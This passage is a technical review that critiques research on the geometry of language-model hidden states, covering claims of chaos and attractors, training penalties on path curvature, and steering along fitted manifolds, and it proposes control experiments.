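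The dimension analysis estimates the correlation dimension from neighbour counts pooled over all pairs of states. The researchers consider its low value in the last layer consistent with low-dimensional chaos, but they don't treat it as a precise dimension because the value changed with the choice of distance measure. This result doesn't establish chaos either, since even a random walk can look low-dimensional.

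When the model sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6, the pattern in the last layer broke down. The paper concludes that randomness suppresses the chaotic dynamics. But greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, tends to make text more repetitive, and repetition brings states close together, so the pattern may come from repetition instead. Comparing greedy and sampled texts with equal amounts of repetition would separate these explanations.

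The paper subtitled "How chain-of-thought LLMs can look for an answer" suggests that language models operate near the "edge of chaos", where a system responds to its input without becoming unstable, and cites earlier work linking this regime to greater computational power. Despite the subtitle, it doesn't test whether chaos helps a model search. One could test this by measuring how quickly runs diverge on many problems and checking whether faster divergence leads to more distinct approaches and more correct answers.

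### Cycles in text and attractors in hidden states

Better evidence for attractors comes from repeated paraphrasing, in which a model rewrites a passage, then rewrites its own version, and so on. *Chaos in reason* cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which these sequences settled into repeating cycles and the language became less varied. A simple cycle might alternate between "The meeting began late" and "The meeting started late".

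Repeated paraphrasing must eventually cycle if the model always picks the most probable token and the passages have a maximum length. There are only finitely many possible passages, so one must recur, and everything after it repeats. The same argument applies to greedy generation with a fixed window. But the vocabulary and window size in *Chaos in reason* allow more than 10<sup>16,000</sup> different windows of text, so a cycle could be far too long to observe. The paraphrasing result is informative because its cycles are short enough to find.

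To show that a cycle is an attractor, one would also have to change a few words and check that later paraphrases return to it. Even then, the attractor would belong to the process of repeated rewriting, where each step produces a whole passage, rather than to the trajectory across tokens. The hidden states repeat only because the same text produces the same states, and they need not be drawn towards any region while the model writes a passage.

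The medium-sized attention windows come closer to a test of hidden states, since the newest states recovered from the disturbance. But both runs received the same tokens, so they would have converged even without an attractor. A more convincing test would have the model continue two differently worded versions of a passage and compare the hidden states as it does. If the states moved closer together while the words still differed, and did so more than for unrelated passages at the same positions, shared input tokens could not explain the convergence.

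## Does training or steering by the manifold assumption work?

A pattern in recorded hidden states could be a by-product that the model never uses, so intervening on the states is a stronger test than observing them. If generation depends on a manifold, moving a state along it should produce behaviour the model already shows, and moving the state equally far off it should damage behaviour in predictable ways. Similarly, if good text follows smooth paths, training a model towards such paths should help it learn.

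The pushes have to be equally large, because a network often behaves oddly when its states differ greatly from the usual ones. A large push would likely cause damage even if the usual states formed separate clouds instead of a smooth surface.

### Training with a penalty on bends

A geodesic is the straightest possible path on a surface, such as a great circle on a globe. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, propose the "Geodesic Hypothesis", which holds that error-free text traces geodesics on a smooth semantic manifold and that these are nearly straight over short stretches. During training, they pick three random positions *s* < *r* < *t* in a text and add a penalty to the usual next-token loss:

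$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\,\bigl[1-\cos(h_t-h_r,\;h_r-h_s)\bigr]$$

Here *h* is a final-layer hidden state and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets is 0 if the two displacements point in the same direction, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they point in opposite directions. It measures straightness in the surrounding space, not along a surface, so even a great circle would incur a penalty. Huang and colleagues allow for this by keeping *λ* small.

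They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six data sets, including school maths, database queries and open questions, then tried other model families and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. The penalty improved accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning across these comparisons. Their best-known result is on NL-RX-SYNTH, where a model translates English descriptions into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The model trained with the penalty on one-sixteenth of the examples was as accurate as the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning on all of them.

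Huang and colleagues say this result violates the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to the amount of training data. But those laws describe models trained from scratch, while this experiment adapted already trained models to one narrow task. The smaller data set also didn't reduce the amount of training, because the model made sixteen times as many passes through it. *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026), a follow-up, says the result holds across several model families, although the reduced-data experiments used only three sizes of Llama.

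### How straight can a text be?

Without the penalty, the term in brackets was about 1.4 after fine-tuning. Unrelated states would give 1.5, so the ordinary path had hardly any forward direction. Huang and colleagues compare this with Brownian motion, but a random walk would give 1.0. With *λ* = 0.08, the term fell to 0.6, an angle of about 66 degrees. Accuracy was slightly higher at *λ* = 0.02, where the penalty straightened the path less.

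These numbers don't rule out the hypothesis, because it concerns error-free trajectories, which nobody can observe, and treats departures from them as noise. But a perfectly straight path could not produce ordinary text. A token's score is a linear function of the final-layer state, so the difference between any two tokens' scores changes at a constant rate along a straight line. A token that has the highest score at two points on the line therefore has the highest score everywhere between them.

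Huang and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with "Paris to France is Rome to Italy", which they place almost on a straight line. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token must choose "to" after "Paris" and again after "Rome", but not in between, which is impossible on an exactly straight path. The sideways movement treated as noise in the theory must therefore help determine which words the model chooses.

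The derivation has a related problem. It represents a text as one long vector with a separate block of numbers for each position, and each new token fills the next empty block. Successive steps change different blocks, so they are always perpendicular. The path therefore turns 90 degrees at every token, although the hypothesis describes it as locally straight.

### The Lyapunov tube

The penalty on angles doesn't limit how far a path strays. Nguyen and colleagues address this in ControlJEPA by drawing a straight line, the chord, between the states at the start and end of a segment. They measure each state's perpendicular distance *e*<sub>*t*</sub> from the chord relative to the chord's length *v*:

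$$V_t = \frac{\lVert e_t\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}, \qquad V_{t+1} \le \gamma V_t + \tau$$

For a chord of length 10 and a state 2 units away from it, *V* is 0.04. Training encourages the stability condition expressed by the inequality, with *γ* below 1. If the inequality holds at every step, *V* never exceeds *τ*/(1−*γ*), so the path stays inside a tube around the chord. With *γ* = 0.9 and *τ* = 0.01, *V* is at most 0.1, so the tube's radius is about 32% of the chord's length.

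Nguyen and colleagues used the earlier study's data sets and models. They report gains of about 10 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning on both GSM8K and NQ-Open, and of about 6 and 4 points, respectively, over Semantic Tube Prediction. They took the number of training passes and the learning rate from earlier work, but tuned *λ*, *γ* and *τ* for their method. Their method had two more adjustable settings than Semantic Tube Prediction, which could account for some of its lead.

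The results also show that a tight tube is harmful. With *γ* = 0.8, perpendicular distances shrank towards zero and accuracy fell to 28.7%, compared with 86.8% at *γ* = 0.95. Nguyen and colleagues prove that states very close to a line can produce only a narrow range of next-token probabilities, unless the model enlarges the weights that turn states into scores. They therefore recommend a soft penalty that lets the model break the stability condition at some steps.

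In that setting, the stability theory guarantees little. Its upper bound on the average *V* is (*τ* + *L*)/(1−*γ*), where *L* is the value of the tube penalty, which settled near 0.69. With *γ* = 0.95, the bound is about 14, which corresponds to a tube radius almost four times the chord's length. Completely unrelated states would have a *V* of only about 0.75, so they would easily satisfy the bound.

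The penalty may also be simpler than it looks. It applies a function called softplus to the violation *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> = *V*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *γV*<sub>*t*</sub> − *τ*. Softplus is close to ln 2 + *ε*/2 when *ε* is small, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Averaging over a long segment then gives

$$L \approx \ln 2 - \frac{\tau}{2} + \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\bar V$$

In this approximation, *τ* has no effect on training, and *γ* only sets the strength of an ordinary penalty on the average squared distance from the chord. Lowering *γ* from 0.95 to 0.8 makes the penalty four times stronger, which could explain the fall in accuracy without reference to stability.

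A model can also reduce *V* without straightening its path. If the chord in the earlier example grows from 10 to 20 while the state stays 2 units away, *V* falls from 0.04 to 0.01. Nguyen and colleagues found that the chord grew substantially at the better setting. When they did not divide by the chord's length, the model shrank all its distances instead, and accuracy dropped to 6.3%.

The training's effect on the states lasted after the penalty was switched off. When the models then generated new text, ControlJEPA's states stayed closest to the chord and their distance from it varied least. This shows that a model can learn to keep its path inside a tube, but not that models trained in the ordinary way have such a tube, and their measured paths suggest that they don't.

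### Geometry or ordinary regularisation?

Penalising bends could help even if no manifold exists, because the penalty could act as regularisation, a restriction during training that discourages a model from memorising its examples. Similarly, penalising large weights can help a model whose true weights are not small. This explanation is especially plausible for the experiment with one-sixteenth of the data, because many passes through a few examples make memorisation easy.

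A suitable control would penalise bends along a scrambled path through each training text, visiting the positions in a random order that stays fixed throughout training. *λ* would need adjusting until this penalty changed the model's weights as strongly as the original. If accuracy improved just as much, the benefit could not come from smooth movement through the text. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues report a control of this kind. It would also be useful to compare the new penalties with ordinary regularisation tuned just as carefully.

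Huang and colleagues compared their penalty with several alternatives. One hid part of the text and trained the model to recover the missing displacement from the rest. It did worse than the original penalty, which is some evidence that additional objectives don't all work equally well. But it also gave the model a different task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the geometry.

Another alternative penalised the angle between each pair of consecutive steps. This is the most direct way to enforce a locally straight path, but it did worst of the four families of penalties tested. The successful version compares displacements that may span many tokens. It may help by making the states drift steadily from the start of a text to its end, and such drift would not require smooth steps or a surface.

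They also tested whether the penalty preserves diversity. Some regular expressions in the data end in ".\*" and others in ".\*.\*", which mean the same thing. The penalised model got 88.5% of the first kind right and 68.0% of the second, compared with 29.9% and 28.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning did badly even on the common ending, so these results are clearer evidence that the penalised model learned the task better than that it kept separate trajectories apart.

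### Steering along a curve

Steering changes a model's output by changing a hidden state while the model runs. The usual method adds a fixed vector, which moves the state in a straight line. If the states for the days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line between opposite days passes through the centre, where no day's states lie. A path around the circle would pass through the days in between.

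In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" At layer 28, they averaged the hidden states for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's usual output probabilities. Then they moved the state from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line between the same endpoints, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the second curve.

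| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Lower scores mean more natural outputs. The ratios are easier to interpret than the scores. The paper defines each score as an average distance along the path, but an average of 5.21 would mean almost no overlap with the usual outputs. The scores may instead be totals over many points.

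The curved path was 2.6 to 3 times better in every task. Probability moved in order from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curved path, but tended to jump between distant answers along the straight line, where unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues also reversed the experiment. They chose a path through the usual outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it. The states they found lay closer to the fitted curve than a straight line did, with an *R*² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. They searched only within the leading directions of the space in which they had fitted the curve, so the result doesn't rule out other hidden states that produce the same outputs.

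Other work reports similar advantages. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model whose predictions followed a bell curve, moving the curve's mean from 300 towards 700. By the time the mean reached 500, linear steering had made the curve much wider, while steering along the fitted manifold had roughly kept its width. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports better control in models of up to 4 billion parameters, particularly where the states are strongly curved, though it requires extra computation.

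*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns from the model's outputs which paths to take, without labelled answers or a prescribed circle or line. It reached the intended answer in all four arithmetic tasks of a standard benchmark, but its paths were more natural than those of other methods only when there were few possible answers.

### What a fitted curve can establish

These experiments are much better evidence than a plot of hidden states, because changing the path's geometry changed the output. But a path that stays near the model's usual states should do better than one that leaves them, whatever shape those states form. The curve from Tuesday to Friday was fitted to pass through the average states for Wednesday and Thursday, and the straight line was not.

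The main experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues compare the fitted curve only with the direct line. A better comparison would connect the same averages with short straight segments. If this jagged path worked as well as the smooth one, staying near known states would be enough, without a smooth curve. Another control, equivalent to scrambling, would fit a smooth curve through the averages in the wrong order, such as Tuesday, Sunday, Thursday, Friday.

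They also report that distances along the two curves are almost perfectly correlated, at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for letters and ages. Much of this correlation follows from measuring along a path, so it is weaker evidence of a shared geometry than it appears. In both spaces, the distance from age 20 to age 30 is the sum of 10 short steps, and the distance from 20 to 60 is the sum of 40. If the steps are roughly equal in length, the totals will correlate closely whatever shape the curves have. Even points scattered at random would produce a high correlation, because in a space of many dimensions they are all about equally far apart.

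In a more informative experiment, the model read a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved sheet to the resulting states. Moving along one of the sheet's two coordinates changed the predicted row while the column stayed nearly the same, and moving along the other changed the column. The model had learned this arrangement from the prompt, so a fixed list of associations from training can't explain the result.

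The loop for weekdays and the line for ages come from separate fits and could be separate small manifolds, so they don't establish one surface for all meanings. To support the idea of a single semantic manifold, a surface fitted to some subjects would have to predict which changes are safe for other subjects.

The experimenter also chooses the path in these tests. A model that answers "Friday" doesn't first pass through the states for Wednesday and Thursday, so successful steering shows how its outputs depend on a state, not how its states move during generation. Wurgaft and colleagues measured only next-token probabilities, so their comparison doesn't show whether curved steering keeps whole passages fluent. They leave longer outputs and more abstract behaviour, such as flattery or refusal, to future work.

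### Attractors that the experimenter adds

Kayama (2026), in *Semantic Lenia*, does intervene on the path of a growing text. The name comes from Lenia, a simulation in which simple local rules produce moving, lifelike patterns. Kayama chooses a target concept, averages the vectors of several related tokens, and measures the similarity *U* between this average and the model's current final-layer state. The decoder then changes the token scores *z* before sampling:

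$$z' = z + \alpha\,G(U)\,S$$

*S* contains each token's similarity to the concept, *α* is the strength of the force, and *G* determines its direction. *U* runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 when the state is perpendicular to the concept. If *G* peaks at *U* = 0.5 with a width of 0.05, it is 1 at the peak, zero at about 0.56 and −0.73 at 0.60. The decoder therefore favours related tokens at moderate similarity, suppresses them when the text gets too close to the concept, and does nothing when *U* is below about 0.44.

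Kayama tested 779 combinations of peak and width at each of three strengths in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B. In a limited range of settings, the text reportedly kept returning to the concept for more than 150 steps, whereas under a constant force it soon got stuck repeating itself. Kayama calls this sustained pattern a "chaotic-like attractor". Llama-3.1-70B needed a stronger force.

If so, the model and the added force produce the attractor together, much as a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees though the room has no tendency of its own to stay there. The limited range of workable settings shows how much force the model can tolerate before its text breaks down. To find a natural attractor, one would switch the force off partway through a text and check whether the states kept returning to the same region, compared with unsteered texts on the same subject.

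The method also can't test what happens off a manifold. Like DMET's adaptive decoder, it changes only which tokens the model generates. The unaltered model would compute the same hidden states for the same text, so if its states lie on a manifold, the steered states do too.
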